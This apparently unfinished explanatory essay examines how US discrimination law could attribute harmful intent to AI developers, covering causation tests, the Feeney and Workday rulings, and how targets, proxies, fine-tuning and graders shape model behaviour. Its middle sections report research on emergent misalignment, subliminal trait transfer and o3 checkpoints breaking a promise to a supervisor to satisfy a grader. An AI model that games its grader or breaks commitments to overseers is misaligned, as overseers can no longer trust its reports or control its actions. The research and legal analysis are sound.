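# Attributing harmful intent to developers of AI models: the sole-intent, motivating-factor and but-for tests

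## How a claim about a model's harmful behaviour is built

When an AI model harms someone, a court may have to decide whether any person intended the harm, and whether that intent affected the outcome. American lawyers have argued over both questions for decades in employment cases, mostly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. These questions are harder to answer about a trained model because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. People choose data and a target, and an automatic process adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the target. The finished model may do things that nobody on the team asked for.

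Suppose an employer buys a model to screen job applications. Over a year, the model recommends 30 of every 100 men for interview and 20 of every 100 women, though the two groups have similar qualifications. No engineer wrote a rule about women, and the employer never asked for one. A rejected applicant sues, and the court has to work out whether anyone intended the difference in rates.

The case is invented, but Amazon had a similar problem. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to review applicants' CVs. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. Most of the CVs it was trained on came from men, according to the Oman Observer's reprint of the report, *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*. The tool marked down CVs containing the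 word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but people who knew the project said this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company eventually disbanded the team.

Current models more often favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, on about 6,000 real job adverts. Each model answered yes or no to calling back made-up applicants, in 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman with otherwise matching profiles. The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, called back men 1.92 percentage points more often. Of the 12 later models, ten called back women more often, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The models were given a bare instruction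 and answered in one word, so the results are weak evidence about any particular product an employer might buy. Still, the claimant in the invented case could easily be a man, and Title VII protects him on the same terms.

The earlier audits that *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews mostly reach similar conclusions, with one exception. Sivakaminathan and Musi found that ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered wording of job adverts. Employers write those adverts, so the cause of a skewed result may lie outside the company that trained the model.

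### The parties and the stages of the work

Four parties are involved in a model like this one. The data supplier provides the examples the model learns from, such as old applications. The developer is the company or person that trains or fine-tunes the model and supplies it. The deployer, here the employer, uses the model on other people. The user, for instance a recruiter who reads the recommendations, works with it day to day. One company can fill several of these roles. An employer that retrains a bought model on its own hiring records supplies data, does a developer's work and deploys the result.

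People make choices at each stage of the work:

- Training data are the examples from which the model picks up patterns, in this case past applications and what became of them.
- The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. People choose it before training starts, and a simple one would be the share of past hiring decisions that the model predicts correctly.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data or feedback to change its behaviour.
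- Deployment instructions are text that sets the finished model's task and leaves the model itself unchanged. Gao and colleagues told every model in their audit to act as a hiring manager.

A claimant (the person who brings the case) can therefore blame many different people. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers and testers who select data and then build and adjust the system, and the users, who may use it in ways nobody foresaw. The people involved can even change from one use to the next, because some systems draw on different technologies and datasets each time they run. Job applicants have already sued one supplier, Workday, which provides hiring software to employers.

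### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex. Few employers announce such a reason, so the Supreme Court has developed a way to prove intent from circumstantial evidence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, lays out the steps. The claimant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that the job then stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. Finally, the claimant must prove that this reason is a pretext for discrimination. Courts also use other frameworks, and the chapter uses the phrase "a vast morass" to describe the full picture.

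The employer's step changes when a model did the screening. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer in that position can reply that it followed the model's recommendation. If that is true, the claimant will gain little by trying to prove that the employer lied, and has to examine why the developers built the model as they did.

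In 2022, the federal government sued Meta over housing adverts on Facebook. Meta's algorithms delivered adverts for homes in majority-Black areas disproportionately to Black users, and adverts for homes in majority-white areas disproportionately to white users. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts that the government alleged Meta had intentionally discriminated by race through its design and use of these algorithms. Meta settled and agreed to add another algorithm that rebalances the results. No court ruled on intent, so the case is useful mainly as an example of how a claimant might frame the allegation.

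Disparate impact requires no intent, only a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In the invented case, the claimant would start with the figures, 30 in 100 against 20 in 100. The employer would then have to show that its screening is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it did, the claimant could still win by showing that the employer had refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

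The idea of looking at results came out of a case where intent was easy to suspect, because the employer had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect. Looking at results can catch an employer that hides its motives well. It also catches an employer with no bad motive, which is much of its appeal for AI, where anyone with the records can count the outcomes but hardly anyone can reconstruct the reasons for them.

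Intent still matters to a claimant who could win on effects alone, partly because it affects which damages are available. The U.S. Code's *Civil Rights* chapter allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination in employment, but not for a practice that is unlawful only because of its disparate impact. Intent also matters when the employer is a government body and the claim rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the Supreme Court has read that guarantee as barring only intentional discrimination.

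The standard of proof in these civil cases is the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. This is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, but it has still proved hard to meet. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* quotes the legal scholar Katie Eyer's summary of one dataset, in which 4 of every 100 discrimination claimants who litigated to a conclusion obtained any relief. The count excludes everyone who settled, so it understates how many people get something. Part of the explanation is that applicants cannot see how an employer decides and the employer seldom has to tell them, and this applies just as much to AI.

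### Two causal links

When an employer uses a hiring model, a claimant who wants to connect somebody's bad motive to her rejection must prove two causal links. The first runs from the person's motive to a design decision, and the second from that decision to the model's output and the harm. The model's designers never meet the applicant. They make the design decision, perhaps years earlier, and the model then produces thousands of recommendations. In a traditional case, the person with the motive also makes the harmful decision, as when a manager sees a woman's name on an application and throws it away.

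Either link can hold without the other. Suppose a manager at the developer adds a penalty for career gaps, which can be a proxy for motherhood (a measured feature that stands in for it). He adds it because he wants fewer mothers in the workforce, but the training data are already so skewed that the model would reject exactly the same women without it. His motive caused the design decision, but the decision did not change who was rejected. Suppose instead that he adds the penalty only because he believes people with career gaps quit sooner, without thinking about women, and that it accounts for most of the women's rejections. The design decision then caused the harm without any bad motive behind it, and the rejected women would have to rely on disparate impact.

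The second link can also break after the model has produced its output. According to the Oman Observer, Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. A woman who got a low score from the tool would have had to show that the score contributed to her rejection, because a recruiter might have rejected her for other reasons.

### Three tests for how much intent is enough

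People usually act for more than one reason. A developer may want to sell a product, keep a client and also reduce the number of women hired. The law has several tests for how much the forbidden reason must contribute. The three that matter here, from hardest to easiest for the claimant, are the sole-intent, but-for and motivating-factor tests.

Under the sole-intent test, the defendant is liable only if the forbidden aim was its only aim.

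Under the but-for test, the defendant is liable only if the outcome would not have happened without the forbidden reason. That reason does not have to be the only one. The Supreme Court applied this test to Title VII in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020).

Under the motivating-factor test, which the U.S. Code (2011) sets out for Title VII claims, a defendant is liable if the forbidden reason played a part in the decision, even if the defendant would have made the same decision without it.

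The conduct of the developer with mixed reasons does not meet the sole-intent test, because the developer also wanted sales. Under the but-for test, the answer depends on what it would have done if it had not cared either way about the number of women. Under the motivating-factor test, a claimant need only prove that the wish for fewer women was one of the reasons. In *Nassar*, a 2013 U.S. Supreme Court case about retaliation against an employee, the dissenting justices compared the two easier tests and called but-for causation the "stricter" standard.

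The sole-intent and motivating-factor tests concern a person's reasons, so they apply mainly to the link from motive to design decision. A court can apply the but-for test to that link or to the link from design decision to harm. In the career-gap example, the manager might never have added the penalty without his bias, but the rejections would have happened anyway. The but-for test would then be met for the design decision but not for the harm.

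The choice among the tests matters more now that more of the law depends on intent. The AI provisions of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 2026, use the phrase "sole intent" for some harms, but the ban on discrimination requires only "the intent". Federal agencies are moving away from judging discrimination by its effects. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has dropped disparate-impact claims under the credit discrimination law but kept disparate-treatment claims. Applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does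 not amend Title VII. The opinion also leaves claims under state law in place.

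## What developers choose and what training produces

The developer of the hypothetical hiring model must decide what it should predict, which records it learns from, what training rewards, which finished version to ship, and how to adjust and instruct that version afterwards. Each decision has effects the developer wanted and others that nobody asked for. Some of the unrequested effects are easy to predict, while others have surprised the whole field. These differences matter to anyone trying to show that a person meant the harm or that a particular decision caused it.

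Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that human intention is involved at every stage, because no machine learning system can start training until somebody has given it a goal. That is true, but a person who chooses a goal does not thereby choose everything that results from pursuing it.

### The target

The target is what a model learns to predict. Hospitals want to know which patients will need the most care next year. No database records need, but insurance records include cost.

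In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed the effects of using that column in a commercial algorithm that picked patients for extra help, with dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year in the United States. The developer left race out of the inputs and set total medical cost in the coming year as the target.

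The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, and compared people with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

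The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. The likely reasons include poorer access to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant understating how ill Black patients were.

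To check this, the team trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The choice of target therefore explains the difference. Few studies of a system in real use show so clearly that a design decision changed a model's output. Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had simply followed the score.

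Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at the manufacturer wanted Black patients to get less care. Cost was the usual target across the industry, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%.

The manufacturer could probably have predicted the problem. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone who considered that fact alongside the choice of target could have worked out the direction of the error, though not its size.

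### The data, and why deleting a trait does not delete its influence

A developer who picks a set of records also gets whatever patterns they contain. Deleting the protected trait, the obvious precaution, usually fails because other columns carry some of the same information.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to the employer in past years, and 100 of the men and 400 of the women had a career gap. Recruiters ignored the gaps and hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The developer now deletes sex from the records and trains a model to predict hiring from career gaps alone.

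Of the 500 people with a career gap, recruiters had hired 30 men and 80 women, which is 22%. Of the 1,500 people without one, they had hired 270 men and 120 women, which is 26%. The model will learn to mark down a career gap, although no recruiter did. Its average prediction is 25.6% for men and 24.4% for women, so deleting sex from the data has shrunk the difference from 10 points to 1.2. A real CV contains many more features that differ a little between men and women, such as colleges, hobbies and choice of words. A model that combines them can reproduce much more of the original 10-point difference. Amazon's tool did something similar when it marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

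The developer could try to delete the proxies too, but many of them also contain information the employer has good reason to want. Deleting a proxy sometimes improves the model, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains when. Its main example is the risk score that helps American judges decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. Judges care about future crime, but the records show only arrests.

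Two people may have the same number of past arrests when only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. A model trained on arrests will still give that person the higher risk score if neighbourhood is one of its inputs, because another arrest is more likely there. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a developer should drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Nobody observes crime directly, so the team had to simulate the offending when they tested this rule on 25,918 real felony cases. A developer who applies the rule has to make an assumption about how the feature relates to crime, which the training data cannot confirm.

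A developer can be nearly certain in advance that some proxy for sex or race will remain in the data, but usually learns only from testing which proxy it is and how strongly the model relies on it.

### The objective

The target is what a model is trained to predict, and the objective is the measure of how well it does so. Developers often choose average accuracy as the objective, which gives a small group little weight even though it sounds neutral.

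A model might be trained on 1,000 past applications, 900 from men and 100 from women. One version gets 10% of each group wrong, making 100 mistakes. Another gets 8% of the men and 25% of the women wrong, making 97. Training for average accuracy favors the second version because it makes fewer mistakes. Nobody chose to make the model less accurate for women, but anyone who knew how few women were in the data could have seen the risk, and counting the errors by sex would reveal the disparity in minutes.

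Shortcuts are harder to predict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two well-known examples. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, and a model for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both scored well in training. The developers knew that shortcuts happen, but they had no simple way to list in advance the ones their data allowed.

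### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two training runs with the same data, objective and settings can produce different models that score equally well, because training involves random steps, such as the order in which the examples arrive. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that models with the same accuracy can treat groups differently, so when one has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. They add that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look, because every development choice rules out some of the candidates. They want the law to require a search in employment, housing and credit. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

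Critics reply that a search like this could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a rule for stopping. A developer keeps retraining with new random seeds until training one more model would cost more than the expected reduction in the gap is worth. The developer decides how much each unit of reduction is worth. On public credit and housing data, the gains had shrunk to hundredths of a percent per extra model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than ten. These results suggest that the search need not be endless and that a firm can gain only so much from reseeding alone. Changing the features or the target may achieve more, as it did for the health algorithm.

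Multiplicity means that developers can choose among equally accurate models, and they can have a reason for their choice. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests that they may owe an explanation for it. Suppose a team trains 20 equally accurate versions of the hiring model, in which men's interview rate exceeds women's by 3 to 12 percentage points. One manager ships the first version without checking the gap, which happens to be 12 points. Another manager looks at all 20 and picks the same version because he prefers men. The two products are identical, so inspecting the model could not reveal which manager had a bad motive.

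### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model usually learns the behaviour in the examples its developer picked. Sometimes it learns a good deal more.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant gave no warning. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

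The experiment had two controls, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in their follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the original insecure answers, but users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the original tests.

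The class control is the more informative of the two because its models trained on the same bad code and only the users' requests differed. The code alone therefore cannot explain the wider change. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant would write flawed code for a teacher, whereas slipping it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious, and that training on many such examples pushes a model towards malice in general. In this account, the malice belongs to the character in the examples. The researchers had no ill will, and neither would a developer who fine-tuned a model on careless code by accident.

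Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model twice, and only two, both very large, showed the effect both times. One of these was DeepSeek-V3.1. When it had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, it wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

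The misalignment also appeared late in training, when the models had mostly learned the coding task. Stopping training early avoided it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes part of the effect to quirks of the datasets and tests.

Later work found some misalignment even in the class control. Dubiński and colleagues trained a later model, GPT-4.1, on the same class data. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews other mixed results and calls the control "a graded quantity, not a floor". Asking for the code openly clearly reduces the effect but does not always remove it.

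Researchers have not settled why such narrow training causes such broad misbehaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one account, which is that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution for training to reach than misbehaviour confined to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rival explanations rest on such different models and data that researchers cannot yet test them against each other. For now, a developer can know that the risk exists without being able to predict whether a given model will misbehave in this way.

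### Training on another model's output

Developers often fine-tune a model (the student) on text that another model (the teacher) produced. They can read and filter that text as a safeguard, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that an effect they called subliminal learning can bypass it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, for example, then has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers. The student model, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before training.

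The effect can be large, but it is fragile. In one of the tests by Nief and colleagues, 8.9% of the student model's answers mentioned wolves before training, and 50.4% did after it trained on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in the student's training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's internal numbers instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and takes less computation.

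Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, treat the phenomenon as general. They found it in seven new tasks, and they cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's internal numbers towards the teacher's if the two models share a starting point. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the theorem gives only the direction of the movement, not how much of the trait will show. A shared starting point may not be necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes recent evidence of transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

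Egan and colleagues also offer a way to look for an unknown trait. They fine-tune the same base model on each of several datasets from the teacher and isolate the change common to all the resulting models. Exaggerating that change makes the trait obvious, and the model mentions the animal even in unrelated conversations.

These experiments show that reading the training data is not always enough to predict what a model will learn from it. The trait passed on was mostly a fondness for animals. A preference for male applicants might be passed on the same way, but the experiments do not show this.

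### Human feedback and automated graders

Many chatbots go through a further stage in which people rate their answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The developer decides who does the rating and what guidance they get. The model learns to produce whatever the raters approve of, which may differ from what the developer intended. If recruiters rated the hiring model's recommendations, it would learn their preferences, including ones they would never write down.

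Developers also use automated graders, such as a set of tests that code has to pass. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that does what they want looks the same as one that does whatever scores well. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety evaluator Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which had not included safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means.

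Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

| Saved version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

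The difference between the two sets of documents grew from 16 points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

To rule out that later versions simply follow any new document more closely, the researchers ran comparisons without the grader. These set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law, on harmless points of coding style. The gaps in these comparisons barely changed over training, while the gaps involving the grader grew. When the researchers tested the method on models deliberately trained to please one party, it identified the right party in most cases but did poorly on the model trained to please users.

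Caution is warranted because the growth was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and because these saved versions are not the o3 that OpenAI sold to customers. Still, nobody at OpenAI set out to build a model that breaks promises. People chose a grader and kept training. Researchers had warned for years that this could teach models to seek the grader's approval, so the general tendency was predictable, though its strength was unknown until someone measured it.

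### Instructions at deployment

The deployer often makes the last choice by writing the model's instructions. If an employer told the model to favour candidates with a long career ahead of them, older applicants would probably be disadvantaged immediately. This stage has the most predictable direct effects, and the employer can easily check them by running the same applications with and without the instruction.

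However, a deployer's instructions can trigger misaligned behavior that comes from training and that the deployer knows nothing about. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the model was instructed to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. A deployer could give that instruction for purely technical reasons, and a developer who had tested the model only on standard questions would not have known to warn the deployer.

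### Four grades of behaviour

Hilbert compares a developer to a die maker, who chooses the odds of an ordinary die but not the roll, and who knows exactly how a die with only one face will land. He writes that a language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, which people have weighted through their choices of data and training. He would grade responsibility by how specific the maker's intention was and how foreseeable the result was. Applying that idea to a trained model's behaviour gives roughly four grades.

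Some behaviour is specified, meaning that someone asked for it through a rule, a target, a set of examples or an instruction. The insecure code that Betley's models wrote is one example, and a penalty for career gaps that a manager adds by hand would be another.

Behaviour is foreseeable if nobody asked for it but someone who knew the field and the data could have predicted that type of behaviour before training, whether or not anyone did. Examples are the health algorithm's bias and a hiring model's use of proxies for sex.

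Developers discover other behaviour after training, through tests, complaints or outside research. Amazon's team found that its tool was marking down CVs containing the word "women's", and Obermeyer and colleagues told the health algorithm's manufacturer what they had found. Once a developer knows what a model does, keeping it in use is a new decision, whatever the developer intended when building it. The law often treats knowledge of a likely harm differently from ignorance of it. What a developer discovers depends on which tests it runs, as the Python example shows.

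Finally, some behaviour is unforeseen, meaning that nobody predicted it or found it before it did harm. A developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2023 and ended up with one that praised Nazis could fairly have called the result unforeseen. That claim would be harder to defend in late 2026, because the research has been published and widely discussed. Even now, a developer could not predict the effect with much confidence, because ten of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not show it consistently.

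## What counts as harmful intent

A developer may want a harmful result, expect it, suspect it or never think about it. People often confuse these states of mind and say a company "meant" to do harm when it only knew about it. Courts distinguish them, so the same evidence can prove intent under one body of law but not under another.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and motive

The usual definitions come from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states followed when they rewrote their criminal law. Civil courts use similar grades, and Hilbert proposes them for AI developers. Suppose a manager adds a penalty for career gaps to the hiring model, and fewer women get interviews as a result. His state of mind could be any of these:

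- Purpose: he wants the result. He adds the penalty so that fewer women get interviews.
- Knowledge: he is practically certain of the result but does not want it. He has seen a test in which the penalty removed 200 women and 50 men from the shortlist, and he keeps it because he thinks it will reduce staff turnover.
- Recklessness: he is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead. An engineer warns him that the penalty may hit mothers, he thinks she may well be right, and he ships the model without checking.
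- Negligence: he is unaware of a risk that a reasonably careful developer would have noticed.

Motive is the reason behind a purpose. A manager who wants to employ fewer women has the same purpose whether he dislikes them, hopes to save on parental leave, or believes he is protecting them from a harsh workplace.

A person who acts knowingly is more certain that harm will follow than one who acts recklessly, and a reckless person notices the risk while a negligent one does not. Purpose and knowledge are harder for an outsider to tell apart, because both managers expect the same shortlist and ship the same code. If the penalty had turned out to affect men and women equally, the first manager's plan would have failed, while the second's would have worked just as well.

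Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they choose as well as the end. A manager who rejects women to save on parental leave therefore intends to reject women, because that is how he saves the money. The manager who is worried about turnover tries to reduce it by rejecting people with career gaps, and the loss of women is a side effect.

The table gives the least that a claimant must prove about the defendant's state of mind under several American rules.

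| Rule | Least that suffices |
|---|---|
| Equal protection (government bodies) and disparate treatment (employers) | Purpose, or explicit use of a protected trait |
| Intentional torts, such as battery | Purpose, or knowledge that the harm is substantially certain |
| Aiding and abetting discrimination in California | Knowledge that the other party is breaking the law |
| Punitive damages in California | Conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety |
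| Negligence | Failure to take reasonable care |

The "substantially certain" rule comes from the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law on torts (civil wrongs for which the victim can sue). Under this rule, someone who blows up a building knowing that a guard is inside intends to injure the guard, even while hoping that he survives. The manager who saw the test results would probably have intended the effect on women in this sense, but discrimination law defines intent more narrowly.

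### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The narrower sense comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifelong preference for many state jobs, ranking any veteran who passed the exam above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. Military policy had kept most women out of the armed forces, and in 1972 they were still less than 2% of enlisted personnel. On each of the 50 sample candidate lists in the record, veterans with lower scores had displaced at least one woman.

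Helen Feeney, who had lost out in this way, argued that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of what they do, so lawmakers must have intended the harm to women. A lower-court judge had agreed, saying the harm was as inevitable as heads being down when a coin lands tails up.

The majority accepted that the legislature must have known most veterans were men, but still ruled against Feeney. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" its effect on a group. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, and the preference would have served that aim equally well if half of them had been women.

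The decision-maker must have wanted the harm to women, but the words "at least in part" mean it need not be the only thing they wanted. The word "reaffirming" matters for AI because it covers a developer who discovers a disparity after training and keeps the model for that reason.

Foreseeability still had some value as evidence. When harm to a group is inevitable, the majority wrote, a court can strongly infer that somebody wanted it. The inference failed in this case because the state had a legitimate aim, which the law's history supported. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, noted that the preference also disadvantaged 1,867,000 men, compared with 2,954,000 women. Many developers could make the same argument. In the invented hiring case, if equal numbers of men and women apply, men are 70 of every 150 people the model rejects.

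Justice Marshall, in dissent, would have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice when the foreseeable effect fell so disproportionately on one sex. That approach would considerably help claimants against AI developers, because the developers have the records, but it has never been the law under the equal-protection guarantee.

### Explicit use of a trait, and features that go with it

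A claimant does not have to prove ill will if the decision-maker used the protected trait openly. Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could prove they were infertile, saying it wanted to protect unborn children. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that this was intentional sex discrimination, because the policy explicitly sorted workers by sex and a kind motive did not make it neutral. In Feeney's case, the Court stated a similar rule for government, that a racial classification is presumptively invalid whatever its stated motive.

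A developer who sets a higher passing score for women, or who makes sex an input that lowers their scores, risks a finding of harmful intent even if he thinks he is helping. Amazon's recruiting tool is harder to classify. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which comes close to naming sex itself, but the penalty came from training and no person had chosen it. If Amazon had found the penalty and deliberately kept it, a claimant could have argued that people had chosen a rule based on sex.

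Courts treat a feature that merely correlates with a protected trait differently from the trait itself. Hazen Paper fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before his pension rights would have vested after ten years' service. He sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. Older workers tend to have longer service, but in 1993 the U.S. Supreme Court called age and years of service "analytically distinct", since a worker under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company and an older worker may have just been hired. An employer can therefore act on length of service while ignoring age.

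In the same ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court left open the possibility that an employer could still be liable if it used pension status as a proxy for age, targeting people with pensions because they are likely to be old. The Court also confirmed that an employer pays extra damages if it knew it was breaking the age law or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The claimant must first prove that age was a reason for the decision.

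### Workday and Meta

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these rules to a supplier of AI hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged that Workday's screening tools were trained on biased data, and he sued for both disparate impact and intentional discrimination.

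On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims go ahead and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. Mobley had done enough to suggest that he was qualified. He had also shown how software could detect his race and age from his CV, which listed a historically Black college and a graduation year of 1995. But he gave no specific fact suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

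Mobley answered that Workday knew about the effects. Judge Lin replied that an employer's mere awareness that a policy harms a protected group does not prove disparate treatment, a rule the federal appeals court for the region had restated a few weeks earlier in a driver's case against Uber. This is essentially Feeney's "in spite of", applied to a private company and its software. Because Mobley had already had one chance to add facts, the judge did not let him rewrite the claim. She allowed him to ask to reinstate it if discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, turned up evidence of discriminatory intent.

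She also described a case that would count as harmful intent, in which a supplier deliberately sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The supplier knows the tool does this, but the employers do not. She used the case to explain why a supplier acting as its customers' legal agent should answer for its own discrimination. It also shows how a proxy can reveal a purpose. Attendance at such a college is not the same as race, but it is hard to think of a reason other than race for excluding everyone who attended one.

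In *United States v. Meta*, the 2022 case over Facebook's housing adverts, the government alleged intentional discrimination in both targeting and delivery. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Meta had built a machine-learning tool that let advertisers select characteristics and reach users who had them. The government argued that Meta had classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied partly on those traits.

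The government alleged that Meta explicitly used protected traits, as Johnson Controls was alleged to have done, so it did not need to show that anyone at Meta wanted Black users to miss out on homes. Mobley alleged only that Workday's tools could infer his race and age from other information. The comparison is limited because Judge Lin ruled on Mobley's allegations, while Meta settled before any judge had ruled on the government's. Still, it suggests that a claimant should look first for protected traits among a model's inputs.

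### An engagement objective kept after warnings

Social media companies train ranking systems to raise engagement, the time and attention users give the product. Suppose employees warn that this objective is harming children, and executives keep it because it makes money. The executives do not want the harm, but they know about it or strongly suspect it.

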